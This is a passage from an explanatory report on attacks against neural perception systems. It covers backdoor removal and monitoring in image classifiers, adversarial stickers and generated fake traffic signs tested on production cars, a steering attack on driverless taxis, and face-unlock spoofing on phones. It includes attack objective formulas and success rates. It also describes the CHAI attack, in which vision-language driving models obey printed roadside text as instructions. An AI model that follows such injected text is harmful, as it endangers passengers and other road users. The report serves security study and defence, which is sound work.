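Fine-tuning, the simplest repair, trains the network further on clean pictures. Experiments by Choudhary and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues showed that its effect varies widely. The TrojAI teams developed more drastic versions. One, called selective amnesia, first trains the network on clean pictures with random labels until it has forgotten both its normal task and the backdoor. It then retrains the network on the normal task with a small number of correctly labelled pictures. The method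 doesn't require knowing the trigger, and its developers report better results than with earlier methods.

Pruning removes neurons or weights that seem to serve the backdoor. The earliest versions relied on the fact that backdoor neurons are often inactive on ordinary pictures. A related method, distillation, trains a new network to imitate the old one on clean pictures, in the hope that it copies the useful behaviour but not the backdoor. One version needed only 5% of the clean training data.

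Input filtering changes or rejects the pictures a network receives, without altering the network itself. One team blurred every picture slightly, because many triggers have sharp edges that blurring smooths away. Blurring wouldn't stop a trigger made of faint, gradual changes in brightness across the picture, and other researchers have already built such triggers.

The best results listed for the image-repair round came from SRI's team, which trained a second network to monitor the first. The second network compares the first network's internal activity on a new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures. One version rejects suspicious pictures, and another adjusts the activity so that the first network gives the right answer. The table compares both versions with simple pruning. The test set had 24 networks.

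| Method | Attack success afterwards | Clean accuracy, backdoored networks | Clean accuracy, clean networks | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting pictures | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activity | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

The report gives the last fidelity score as 0.94 elsewhere. By either figure, the correction worked much better than pruning, which left the networks without backdoors with an accuracy of 51%. A buyer who pruned every network as a precaution would ruin many sound ones.

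However, the monitoring network was trained on 288 sign classifiers that NIST made for the September 2022 round, half of them with backdoors, so it may be less effective against backdoors made in a different way. It also depends on suitable reference pictures. In a separate test, attack success rose from 18% to 26% when five of the 300 reference pictures contained triggers, and to 29% when they came from a different kind of dataset. The backdoor also remains in the original network's weights, so it would work again if the network were used without the monitor.

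Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved and that a defender can't be certain a repaired network is clean. NIST could measure attack success after a repair because it had kept pictures with the triggers. A buyer has no such pictures and can measure only accuracy on pictures without triggers.

Some researchers are trying to replace these measurements with mathematical guarantees. In randomised smoothing, they add random noise during training so that small changes can't alter the network's answer. Such guarantees normally cover only changes up to a fixed size, so they may not cover a pair of sunglasses, which can change a large part of a face.

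## Road tests of manipulated traffic signs

An attacker without access to a car's neural network can still alter the traffic signs its camera records. One experiment with stickers on a stop sign used two small research networks and a smartphone, and did not test how a car would react. In 2017 the press reported the experiment as evidence that a few stickers could confuse self-driving cars. Researchers later tried similar attacks on cars sold to the public, and most of the attacks failed.

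### Stickers on a stop sign

A pattern computed for one photograph of a sign usually stops working when the camera moves. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, looked for a pattern that would work from many positions. They had white-box access to the network $f$ and searched for the change $\delta$ to the sign that minimises

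$$\lambda\,\|M\delta\|_p \;+\; \text{NPS} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\, J\big(f(x_i + T_i(M\delta)),\, y^*\big)$$

The last term averages the penalty $J$ for any output other than the attacker's label $y^*$ over many pictures $x_i$ of the sign at different distances, angles and brightnesses. $T_i$ tilts and scales the pattern to fit each picture. The mask $M$ confines the pattern to a few patches that look like graffiti. The first term keeps the change small, and NPS penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce.

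The main target was a classifier that recognized 17 kinds of American sign with 91% accuracy. The researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. The network classified it as "speed limit 45" every time. In four positions its score for that label was below 0.5, so a car that ignores weak detections might not have registered a speed limit. It would still have missed the stop sign, because the score for "stop" never rose above 0.31.

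A second set of stickers, shaped like the words "love" and "hate", made the network output the attacker's label from only 10 of the 15 positions. The network correctly output "stop" from four of the others, all within 10 feet of the sign.

The team fixed a smartphone to a car and drove towards the sign from about 250 feet away, at up to 20 miles per hour. They took every tenth frame of the video, cropped it to the sign by hand and fed the cropped image to the network. The first set of stickers worked in 84.8% of these frames. Similar stickers worked in 87.5% of frames against a second network, which the team had trained mostly on German signs.

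Cropping the sign by hand makes the attack easier, because in a car a detector has to find the sign first. When the researchers cropped the pictures more randomly, the first network gave a wrong label 90% of the time and the attacker's chosen label 70% of the time. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) argued that the attack did not yet work on detectors, using data that Eykholt's team had shared. Within months, Eykholt and several of the same colleagues had extended their method to detectors.

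Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to classify frames periodically and take a majority vote. Stickers that fool the classifier in 85% of frames would then decide the result of nearly every vote. Many production cars appear to follow a different rule that is much less favourable to the attacker.

### Four cars on a parking roof

Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They call the cars C1 to C4 and, to protect the makers, say only that they are among five models: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. C1 reads stop signs, C3 and C4 read speed limit signs, and C2 reads both.

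They tested three published methods of hiding a sign from a detector: RP2 (from Eykholt's team), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). Nobody had published the code, so they rebuilt all three with advice from the original researchers. On research networks, their versions worked about as well as the original papers reported, and SIB worked rather better. Because they had only black-box access to the cars, they computed the patterns on two substitute networks.

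The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign and drove past it at 5 miles per hour, while the researchers checked whether the sign appeared on the display. Five combinations of car and sign, three methods and two substitute networks made 30 different tests, and the researchers ran each one three times.

The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 tests. It worked all three times in the other two, which both targeted C2's stop-sign recognition, one with RP2 and one with SIB. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for attacks transferred from one network to another.

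The two successes are surprising. RP2 had transferred to other research networks only 18.9% of the time, but it worked against a production car in all three runs. Wang and colleagues could only speculate that C2 has an older network or that its maker tuned it to avoid false alarms. They reported the weakness to the manufacturer.

Each test had only three runs. An attack that works 37% of the time would still succeed in all three about 5% of the time, and one that works 63% of the time would fail in all three equally often. Together, the 84 failed runs are better evidence that these attacks generally don't carry over to production cars. More runs would have taken long enough for the afternoon light to change, which strongly affects such attacks.

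### Signs that stay in memory

While looking for an explanation, Wang and colleagues noticed that the cars' displays didn't always match the camera's current view. A speed limit appeared only once the car was halfway past the sign, which makes sense because the limit starts there. A stop sign stayed on C2's display until the car had passed it.

The researchers parked each car, held up a sign for one to three seconds, and hid it again. After 20 to 60 seconds, they drove the car past the place where the sign had been. In every run, C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there, even when it had been shown for only one second a minute earlier. Ordinary object tracking, which follows a detected object from frame to frame, typically retains the object for at most three seconds after it disappears from view. These cars seem to store the sign together with its position and delete it only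 after driving past.

An attacker who wants to hide a sign from a car that remembers signs has to succeed during the whole approach, because the car stores the sign after detecting it once. C1 showed no such memory but also resisted all six attacks, so memory can't fully explain the resistance. The patterns may not have worked on C1's network.

The low speed of the parking-roof tests may also make cars that remember signs look safer than they are in traffic. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles per hour, but less than four at 30 miles per hour. If it needs one second to store a sign, it gets about 22 chances at the lower speed and fewer than four at the higher. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time at each chance would hide the sign for the whole approach about 10% of the time at 5 miles per hour and about 68% of the time at 30.

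### The odds over a whole approach

Suppose a camera takes 30 usable frames on the way to a stop sign, and an attack hides the sign in 90% of them. If each frame is an independent draw and the car stores the sign after a single detection, the attack succeeds with a probability of

$$0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$$

The same rule helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. If the car classifies a pattern as a stop sign in only 10% of frames, the probability that it stores the sign in memory within 30 frames is 1 − 0.9^30, or 96%.

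The result depends heavily on how many detections the car needs before it stores a sign. The table compares three possible rules for a detector that reports a stop sign in 10% of frames, either because an attack hides a real sign in the other 90% or because a false sign works only 10% of the time.

| Detections needed | Real sign stays hidden | False sign gets stored |
|---|---|---|
| Any one frame | 4% | 96% |
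| Any three frames | 41% | 59% |
| Three frames in a row | 97% | 3% |

Requiring three detections in a row protects a car well against weak false signs but makes real signs easier to hide. Wang and colleagues tested the cars from the outside, so they could establish only that one second of viewing is enough for the three cars with a memory.

Successive frames aren't independent. Two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart show the same stickers in the same light from almost the same place, so an attack that works in one will probably work in the other. If the attack hides the sign in 90% of frames, and 30 frames amount to six independent trials, the chance of hiding the sign in all of them is 0.9^6, or 53%. In the extreme case, where success depends entirely on the light that day, the attack hides the sign for the whole approach on 90% of days.

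Correlation between frames can also work against the attacker. If the stickers always fail within 10 feet of the sign, as the "love" and "hate" stickers often did, the attack might succeed in 90% of frames but never hide the sign for the whole approach. At that distance it may be too late for the car to stop, which a measure based on the display doesn't take into account. An average over frames can't distinguish between these outcomes.

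Wang and colleagues therefore divide the approach into $n$ stretches and measure the success rate $f^i$ in each. If the car can detect an unaltered sign from a distance $d$, drives at speed $v$ and needs a time $t$ to store what it sees, it has $d/(vt)$ chances to store the sign. Their measures for hiding a sign and for making one appear are

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(f_{HA}^{\,i}\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}} \qquad\qquad \text{SysAA} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(1-f_{AA}^{\,i}\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

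SysHA is the probability that an attack hides a sign at every chance the car has to detect it. In an outdoor test on the network it was made for, RP2's printed pattern hid the sign in 100%, 99.9%, 65.4%, 23.8%, 10.0% and 41.8% of frames in successive 5-metre stretches, starting from 30 metres away. The average is 56.8%, but the product of the six rates is only 0.0065. At 13.4 metres per second (30 miles per hour), SysHA is this product raised to the power 30 / (6 × 13.4 × $t$), where $t$ is the time in seconds the car needs to detect the sign. If $t$ is one second, the exponent is 0.37 and SysHA is 15%. If $t$ is half a second, SysHA is 2%.

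Since nobody outside the car companies knows $t$, Wang and colleagues averaged over values from 0.05 to 1 second and over three common speeds. The table shows the results for hiding a stop sign. The last two columns are averages over six research networks that the attacker had no access to.

| Attack | Frames, own network | Whole approach, own network | Frames, other networks | Whole approach, other networks |
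|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 and FTE do better over a whole approach to the sign on unfamiliar networks than on familiar ones, although they fool the unfamiliar networks in fewer frames. To succeed over a whole approach, an attack needs to work evenly at all distances, and a single unfamiliar network on which it happens to do so can raise the average.

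For false signs, the correction is in the opposite direction. SIB also includes a poster that a detector mistakes for a stop sign. On the network it was made for, the poster worked in about a third as many frames as SIB's hiding pattern, but its chance of getting into memory was 87.6%. On the other networks, that chance was 64.2%. A refinement that its inventors had presented as a major improvement raised the success rate per frame by 22% but barely changed the rate for the car's whole approach, which was already 98%.

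These measures are still approximations because multiplying the rates for separate stretches treats the stretches as independent. The calculation with 30 frames has the same weakness, but this formula uses fewer, larger pieces. The ranking should still hold for any car that stores a sign after a brief look: making the car detect a false sign is easier than hiding a real one from it.

### False signs on production cars

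Two members of Wang's team then helped build an attack that exploits this. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that a detector classifies as a traffic sign but a person sees as a logo or street art.

Researchers tested pictures of manipulated traffic signs on two production cars from leading brands, using a false 5 km/h limit for one and a false warning of children crossing for the other. They placed the picture in front of the car or off to the side and drove past it ten times in each arrangement. Between runs, they moved the car away to clear its memory so that one success couldn't count twice. The false sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of runs.

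A comparison of prompts suggests why this works so well. The researchers generated images from descriptions of a stop sign with one feature left out, then tested whether people and detectors recognised a stop sign in them. Without the text, only 19% of people did, but the detectors reported a stop sign 82% of the time. The detectors' rate fell to 62% without the shape and 69% without the colour. The detectors seem to depend less on the word "STOP" than people do, and an attacker can exploit this difference.

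The disguise is imperfect, since 21% of 121 people surveyed thought the pictures contained a real sign and only 41% considered them likely to appear in daily life. The false stop sign worked less well in the dark, when research systems detected it in 47.8% of frames. Ma and colleagues point out that a car that keeps detected signs in memory could still store it.

The test on production cars left out stop signs because one of the cars doesn't recognise them. Ma and colleagues used a driving simulator to test whether a false stop sign would make a car brake. The simulated car stopped in all ten trials of their attack and in none of the trials of three versions of earlier attacks. They attribute the difference to their attack's longer range. In a separate outdoor test, a detector recognised their picture from 30 metres away and SIB's poster only from about 15.

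Other researchers still work on altering real signs. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) cover only the sign's rim, because drivers look at the number or arrow in the middle and are less likely to notice a change at the edge. They report success rates of up to 90% against research networks that classify pictures of signs. Given the results on the parking roof, these rates are weak evidence that the attack would work on production cars.

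### From a missed sign to a collision

In the tests on production cars, both teams checked only what the car displayed, not whether it braked or sped up. The effect on driving depends on the rest of the vehicle and has to be inferred.

If an attack hides a stop sign from a car's camera, the car may still locate the sign using a good map. Most cars on sale probably don't have this backup. Of the 13 brands that Wang and colleagues found to have camera-based sign reading, 12 mention only the camera in their manuals and on their websites. The parking-roof results didn't depend on maps, because the researchers had just put up the signs and no map contained them.

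The car might also recognise the white line on the road where it should stop. A line is hard to see from far away at the low angle of a windscreen camera. If the car sees it from a distance $s$ and begins to brake at once, it needs a deceleration of

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2s}$$

To stop within 15 metres, a car travelling at 13.4 metres per second must decelerate at 13.4² / 30, or about 6 metres per second squared. A half-second delay would require much harder braking, because the car would cover 6.7 metres in that time.

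| Distance at which the car reacts | Braking without delay | Braking after half a second |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 1.8 m/s² | 2.1 m/s² |
| 30 m | 3.0 m/s² | 3.9 m/s² |
| 15 m | 6.0 m/s² | 10.8 m/s² |

Drivers normally brake at 2 or 3 metres per second squared. Braking at 6 is an emergency stop, which a car following closely may not manage, and 10.8 is more than most cars can achieve even on a dry road. With the sign hidden and the line visible only from 15 metres, the car would probably stop some way into the junction.

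If the car detects neither the stop sign nor the stop line, its planner, the software that chooses a path and speed, will treat the junction as one where the car has priority. The car should still brake for a vehicle it detects crossing. But a building or hedge often blocks the view at a stop sign, and at 13.4 metres per second the car covers the last 15 metres in 1.1 seconds, about as long as an attentive driver needs to get a foot on the brake.

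At 50 metres from a stop sign, a driver who is watching the road still has almost four seconds to notice that the car isn't slowing down, and the stickers don't stop a person from recognising the sign. But the driver may not be watching, particularly if the car has handled the last thousand signs correctly. Even a reliable attack would cause a collision only in some of the cases in which it worked, because most of the time nobody is crossing.

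A false stop sign makes the car brake where other drivers don't expect it, so the danger is a rear-end collision. A false limit of 5 km/h on a motorway could be worse than a false stop sign in a town, because the difference in speed between the car and surrounding traffic would be much larger. The driver can override the car by pressing the accelerator, but first has to understand why it is slowing down.

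For driver assistance, the outcome depends mainly on whether the system only shows an icon or also controls the speed. If it only shows an icon, the driver misses a reminder when a sign is hidden, and a false sign is a nuisance. A driverless car has nobody to correct it, but it usually has better sensors and more detailed maps, so a sticker that causes a family car's sign reader to fail might have no effect on it. None of the tests described here used a driverless taxi, and the results from the four cars on the parking roof do not show whether one would be more or less vulnerable.

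### A backdoor in the sign reader

The attacks on production cars failed mostly because the attacker had to guess how an unknown network would respond. Someone who has planted a backdoor in that network doesn't have to guess, and can measure how well the trigger works before the car is sold. This changes the odds over a whole approach:

| Trigger works in | Sign stays hidden in all 30 frames |
|---|---|
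| 90% of frames | 4% |
| 99% of frames | 74% |
| 99.9% of frames | 97% |

These figures again assume that the frames are independent and that one detection is enough. The yellow square in the *BadNets* experiment worked on 90.3% of test pictures, which would put it in the first row. But this was an early experiment, and the researchers had no reason to aim for a higher rate.

Distance also limits a backdoor triggered by something as small as a Post-it note. A stop sign in Eykholt's experiments was 76 centimetres high. At 50 metres, a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree field of view shows it about 25 pixels high, and a Post-it note on it would be two or three pixels wide. The network may well recognise the stop sign before it can make out the note. If the car stores the signs it recognises, the network would then detect the note too late to change the result. The note could still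 work if the car doesn't store signs, or if it lets a later reading replace an earlier one.

Making a sign appear is also easier than hiding one when the attacker uses a backdoor, since a single success as the car approaches may be enough. But ordinary adversarial pictures already succeeded 97% of the time on two production cars, so an attacker who wants to make a sign appear would gain little from planting a backdoor.

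### Whether more sensors help

The usual reply to these findings is that a self-driving car shouldn't depend on one camera. Many also have radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar, which does so with laser pulses, so an attacker would have to deceive all these sensors at once.

Lidar and radar offer limited protection against manipulated traffic signs. Lidar can detect a flat plate beside the road, and radar may detect an object, but the car relies on its camera to read the sign. A map is the most useful second source, though its benefit depends on how the car combines it with the camera. If the car stops whenever the camera detects a stop sign or the map shows one, hiding a sign from the camera has no effect where the map is correct, but a false sign that fools the camera still works. Requiring both sources before stopping would block false signs, but an attacker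 could then succeed by hiding a real one. The car would also ignore temporary signs at roadworks, which aren't on the map.

Extra sensors are more helpful with solid objects. If a camera reports a pedestrian and lidar measures empty space at that spot, the mismatch suggests that one of them is wrong. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the perception of self-driving cars to find out how well this protection has worked. Of these studies, 41 manipulate what a sensor receives, and only six attack the step that combines the sensors. Sixteen propose combining sensors as a defence, often without testing whether it would stop the attack in question.

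There is little evidence either way on whether sensor redundancy works. Some researchers have built objects that mislead camera, lidar and radar at the same time. Khan and colleagues tested another attack, only in simulation, that uses an infrared laser against the camera and false signals against the lidar to make both sensors report the same fake object. On a real road, an attacker would have to aim at two sensors on a moving car and keep the two illusions in the same place.

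Redundant sensors can also share a weakness. Stereo vision uses two cameras side by side and works out distance from the shift between the two images:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{\text{focal length} \times \text{gap between cameras}}{\text{shift}}$$

With two cameras 30 centimetres apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 20 metres away shifts by 15 pixels between the two images. To measure the shift, the software has to find the same point in both images. On a pattern of identical stripes 5 pixels apart, it can easily pick the neighbouring stripe and measure a shift of 20 pixels, which makes the object seem 15 metres away.

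The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The system behind the vehicle misjudged part of it as close enough to trigger automatic braking. Sara Rampazzi's team found the same weakness in several sensors, in conventional software and in neural networks. A striped fence can cause the same error without an attacker.

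The second camera does not help here, because the error arises from comparing the two cameras' images. Lidar would help, since it measures distance without matching patterns. Rampazzi's team instead changed the conventional software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid wrong matches, and modified the neural networks to respond differently to such patterns. They tested these defences in simulation and with a real vehicle, and are due to present the details at a conference in November 2026.

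### Steering a car without a crash

Safety systems look for imminent collisions, but an attacker may not want to cause one. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who wants to divert a driverless taxi with its passenger, or a van carrying cash, to another place.

In the JackZebra attack, a car drives in front of the victim's car and displays patterns on a rear-mounted screen. The patterns make the victim's network steer further left, further right or straight ahead. A camera on the attacker's car tracks the response, and the attacker's software changes the pattern if the victim's car doesn't turn enough. The victim's car still obeys traffic lights and keeps its distance, so a passenger who doesn't know the city might not notice anything.

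In a simulator, the attack brought the victim to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. Sun and colleagues report high success rates against two research driving systems, each of which uses one network to turn camera images directly into a path. They ran their physical tests on a DonkeyCar, a small model car.

Lidar and radar would detect nothing wrong during such a drive, because the road ahead is clear and the car in front is real. A simpler check might work better: separate software could compare the taxi's satellite position with its planned route and raise an alarm after the second wrong turn. Sun and colleagues assume that the victim uses satellite navigation mainly as another input to the same network, but a manufacturer doesn't have to design it that way.

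Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model to decide what to do, which creates another vulnerability. *CHAI* (2026) found that such models treat printed text placed in view of the camera as an instruction. The attack succeeded in 81.8% of cases on DriveLM, a research system for driving. It was also tested on a small robotic car, but not on a production vehicle.

A sticker on a stop sign can make the network misread the sign. In the *CHAI* attack, the model reads the words correctly but wrongly follows them as instructions. A sharper camera or a more accurate network would therefore not prevent this, and might let the model read the text from further away. The system needs a rule for whose instructions to follow, which is difficult to write because a car has to obey some roadside text.

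## Tests of face unlocking on phones and at doors

Holding up a picture of the owner may be enough to unlock someone else's phone, unless the phone can detect that the face is printed on paper. The attacker often doesn't have to guess how an unknown network will respond, unlike the attackers who tried to mislead the sign readers in production cars.

### Phones that open for a printed photo

The British consumer organisation Which? has tested whether a printed photo can unlock phones, trying 208 models since October 2022. The photo unlocked 133 of them (64%), according to Speight's *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data*. The share that unlocked was 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025.

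In July 2026 the Dutch consumer organisation Consumentenbond reported much the same. According to NL Times' *Dutch watchdog finds most smartphones can be unlocked with just a picture* (2026), 92 of 133 phones still on sale (69%) failed, compared with 43% three years earlier. Both sets of results include the OnePlus 15 and phones from Samsung's S25 range, so they are not fully independent evidence.

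In a similar test by Consumentenbond in 2019, 42 of 110 phones (38%) failed. Biometric Update's *More than a third of smartphone facial biometric systems defeated with photo* reports that the testers printed pictures from social media and security cameras, among other sources. A thief could therefore use an existing picture of the owner.

Consumer organisations test whatever phones are on sale, and the mix changes from year to year, so the rising failure rate doesn't show that face-recognition networks have got worse. Price is a poor guide to the result, since a 1,300-euro Oppo and the 1,250-euro Samsung S25 Ultra both failed in the Dutch test.

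Only Apple and Google passed the Dutch test with every model. Speight also lists Samsung's newer Galaxy S26 series among the phones that resisted the photo. iPhones and some "Pro" models from makers such as Honor measure the depth of a face. Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 have only a flat camera image and use machine learning to reject imitations, so a phone can resist a printed photo without a depth sensor.

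Both organisations count each phone as a pass or a fail, so their figures don't distinguish a phone that opens every time from one that opens on the third try.

If a phone unlocks for a photo of its owner, it has a weak sensor or a weak check for living faces, but this isn't evidence that anybody has hijacked its network. The matcher only checks whether two images show the same person, and here they do. A hijacked matcher would accept someone who doesn't look like the owner, perhaps only when that person wears a particular pair of glasses, so testing with photos of the owner would not reveal it.

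### What an unlocked phone gives away

A thief who gets past the lock screen can read messages, look through the owner's pictures and send email in the owner's name. Speight points out that criminals commonly use a victim's email to reset the passwords of other accounts. Google Wallet's history also shows where the owner shops and the last four digits of their bank cards.

Most British banking apps and Google Wallet require a fingerprint or PIN if the phone has only a low-security face system. In STV News' *'Face unlock' feature can be tricked by photos on 60% of phones*, the phone maker Fairphone says that face unlock on its current model opens only the lock screen, and that Android blocks it for payments and banking apps. This limits the direct loss, but a thief with access to the owner's email may still get into an online shopping account with a saved card.

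Makers also defend the feature as a convenience. Speight reports that before turning it on, OnePlus users must read a statement that something resembling the owner could fool the camera "in rare cases". That wording seems too mild for models that a laboratory easily unlocked with a printed photo. Which? considers a warning adequate only if users see a clear statement during the main setup process that a photo or a lookalike could unlock the phone. By this standard, Motorola and OnePlus have released 27 easily fooled models since October 2022 without an adequate warning.

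### The layers of a face lock

A face isn't secret, so a face lock needs liveness detection as well as a matching network. Liveness detection tries to establish that a living person is in front of the camera. Locks with an ordinary camera usually do this with a second network, trained on pictures of real faces and imitations. This network may learn to respond to glare, paper texture or the edge of a screen, but its makers can't tell from the weights which of these it uses. It might therefore reject every printed face in the laboratory but accept one on a kind of paper missing from its training data.

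Depth sensing relies on geometry. A projector casts a pattern of infrared dots onto the face, and a camera a short distance to the side records where they land. The system then calculates depth as in stereo vision, with the projector in place of the second camera.

If the projector and the camera are 2.5 centimetres apart and the focal length is 600 pixels, a dot on a cheek 30 centimetres away shifts by 50 pixels. A dot on the tip of the nose, 2.5 centimetres closer, shifts by 54.5 pixels. On a flat print held squarely in front of the phone, both dots shift by the same amount. If the print is tilted, the shift changes steadily from one edge to the other instead of peaking at the nose.

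A mask can be three-dimensional like a face, so checking depth alone won't stop one. Face ID also uses neural networks to guard against masks. In addition, it checks that the user's eyes are open and directed at the phone, as Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* explains. This check makes it harder to unlock a phone with its sleeping owner's face, though users can turn it off.

Passcode rules also limit what a thief can do by imitating the owner's face. An iPhone requires the passcode after five failed matches. According to Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords*, it also does so after a restart or after 48 hours without being unlocked. Updating the software, erasing the phone and changing the passcode settings always require the passcode, so a thief can't use a mask to lock the owner out permanently. Motorola's phones require a code after a restart or four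 idle hours, so a thief has to find a usable photo quickly.

### Android's classes and Apple's figures

Android divides face and fingerprint systems into three classes. The table gives the main limits. Android calls simpler spoofs Level A and harder ones Level B.

| | Class 3 | Class 2 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers accepted | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Owner rejected | 10% | 10% | 10% |
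| Spoofs accepted overall | 0–7% | 7–20% | 20–30% |
| Simpler spoofs accepted | up to 7% | up to 20% | up to 30% |
| Harder spoofs accepted | up to 20% | up to 30% | up to 40% |
| Any single kind of spoof | up to 40% | up to 40% | up to 40% |
| Longest time before PIN or password | 72 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Available to apps | yes | yes, but can't release keys | no |

All three classes have the same limit for accepting strangers, 1 in 50,000, so a buyer who sees only that figure on a specification sheet can't tell the strongest class from the weakest. The classes differ in how well they withstand imitations and in what they can unlock. Only a Class 3 system can release cryptographic keys that an app has stored on the phone. Banking apps may use these keys to approve payments.

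Under the row for single kinds of spoof, a Class 3 phone may accept one kind of imitation 40% of the time as long as its overall figures stay within the limits, although Android strongly recommends no more than 7%. An attacker who knew which kind it was would use it, so the overall figure could make the phone look much safer than it is. Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reports that specialists criticized even the 7% and wanted a figure closer to 1% for a system that Google describes as strong.

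Apple puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone's phone with Face ID at less than 1 in 1,000,000. The chance rises to as much as 1 in 500,000 with a second enrolled appearance. It is also higher for twins, siblings who look like the owner, and children under 13, whose features may not have fully developed. Neither Apple page gives a comparable figure for masks.

### The odds in five tries

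If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of getting in within five tries is

$$1-(1-p)^5$$

The table applies this formula to several attackers. The 90% is an assumed value for a photo that works well.

| Attacker | Chance per try | Chance in five tries |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger, Apple's figure | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Stranger, Android's limit | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
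| Spoof at the Class 3 limit | 7% | 30% |
| Spoof at the Class 2 limit | 20% | 67% |
| Spoof at the Class 1 limit | 30% | 83% |
| Photo that works well | 90% | 99.999% |

At the highest false-acceptance rate Android allows, someone who looked into 10,000 stolen phones five times each could expect to unlock about one. With good photos of the owners, the same person could unlock nearly every phone that has no working liveness check.

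Repeated tries with the same photo are not independent. If photos of certain owners always work and photos of others never do, extra tries don't raise an attacker's chance of success above 7%. For real systems, the chance probably lies between 7% and the figures in the table.

The Class 1 row may explain how a phone can meet Android's limits and still fail the Which? test. If a photo unlocks a phone 30% of the time, a tester who tries it five times will usually unlock the phone at least once.

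Even with the best published false match rate, a backdoored matcher would accept almost anyone with the trigger on the first try, much as the networks trained on poisoned pictures responded to sunglasses. That rate would still be accurate, because it describes people who don't have the trigger.

### What a laboratory certificate can show

Independent laboratories test some of these figures. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes how to test a system with imitations and report the results, and certification programmes add their own limits. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops ways of logging in without a password, runs one such programme. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2021) requires at least 245 test subjects, each of whom makes five attempts. The laboratory then compares every recorded attempt with the enrolled data of the other 244 people:

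$$245 \times 244 \times 5 = 298{,}900$$

In a simulation with these numbers, 23 wrong acceptances put the upper end of the confidence interval at exactly the limit of 1 in 10,000. If a test produces no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is three divided by the number of different pairs of people. A group of 245 people contains 29,890 pairs, and 3 / 29,890 is about 1 in 10,000. Supporting a claim of 1 in 50,000 this way takes 550 people, and Apple's figure of 1 in 1,000,000 would take about 2,450.

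The pairs are not independent, because a person with a very average face appears in 244 of them and might cause many errors. FIDO's main method accounts for this by repeatedly drawing random groups of people, instead of random comparisons, and calculating the error rate for each group.

A test of this size is good evidence about strangers who resemble the test subjects. FIDO's subjects are all between 18 and 70, so its test provides little information about the children for whom Apple expects more errors.

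To test deliberate attacks, the laboratory tries six simpler and eight more elaborate kinds of imitation. The system may accept each kind at most 15% of the time for the lower certificate and 7% for the higher one. Because the limit applies to every kind, it closes the gap left by Android's 40% figure. The matching threshold must stay the same throughout, so a maker cannot use a strict setting against masks and a lenient one for genuine users.

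Measuring spoof rates precisely takes a long time. Android recommends a margin of error of five percentage points, so a measured rate of 7% could mean a true rate between 2% and 12%. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 800 hours of testing with ten people. Even if a phone rejected photos of all ten, photos might still unlock the phones of up to a quarter of all owners if the weakness depended on the owner's face.

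Android requires independent testing of spoof rates, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication vs AI threats*. For Class 1, the class with the fewest privileges, spoof tests became compulsory only with Android 13. A phone can have a rather high spoof rate and still comply if it is kept in Class 1.

In its 2017 evaluation of face-recognition software, NIST compared stored photographs and reported the false match rate at each matching threshold. Such a test can rank matching algorithms very accurately because evaluators can run millions of comparisons. But it involves no camera or attacker, so a system could do extremely well and still unlock for a face printed on paper.

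Sampling works when the laboratory can draw its test cases from the same population as the cases that will occur in use. This is roughly possible for strangers' faces, but not for masks that don't exist yet. Engineers could reason from the tested cases to new ones if they understood how the lock worked, but because the network is opaque, they have to test every new material or pattern.

A backdoor would be even harder to find by sampling. Suppose a matcher accepts anyone who wears a certain model of glasses, and one person in 10,000 wears it. The chance that at least one of the 245 subjects wears it is about 2.4%. If one did, the laboratory would almost certainly notice, because that person would match the other 244 in all five attempts and cause 1,220 wrong acceptances. But if the backdoor gave access only to the account of one person who wasn't among the subjects, the test would find nothing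 even if a subject wore the glasses.

### Glasses, printed faces and projected light

An attacker can also mislead the matcher itself without having planted anything. *Face De-Identification* (2026) traces this line of research to Sharif and colleagues, whose spectacle frames from 2016 carried a computed pattern. The frames could serve for evasion or impersonation. For a system that compares embeddings, impersonation has the general form

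$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[f(x+M\delta)\cdot f(y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(\delta)$$

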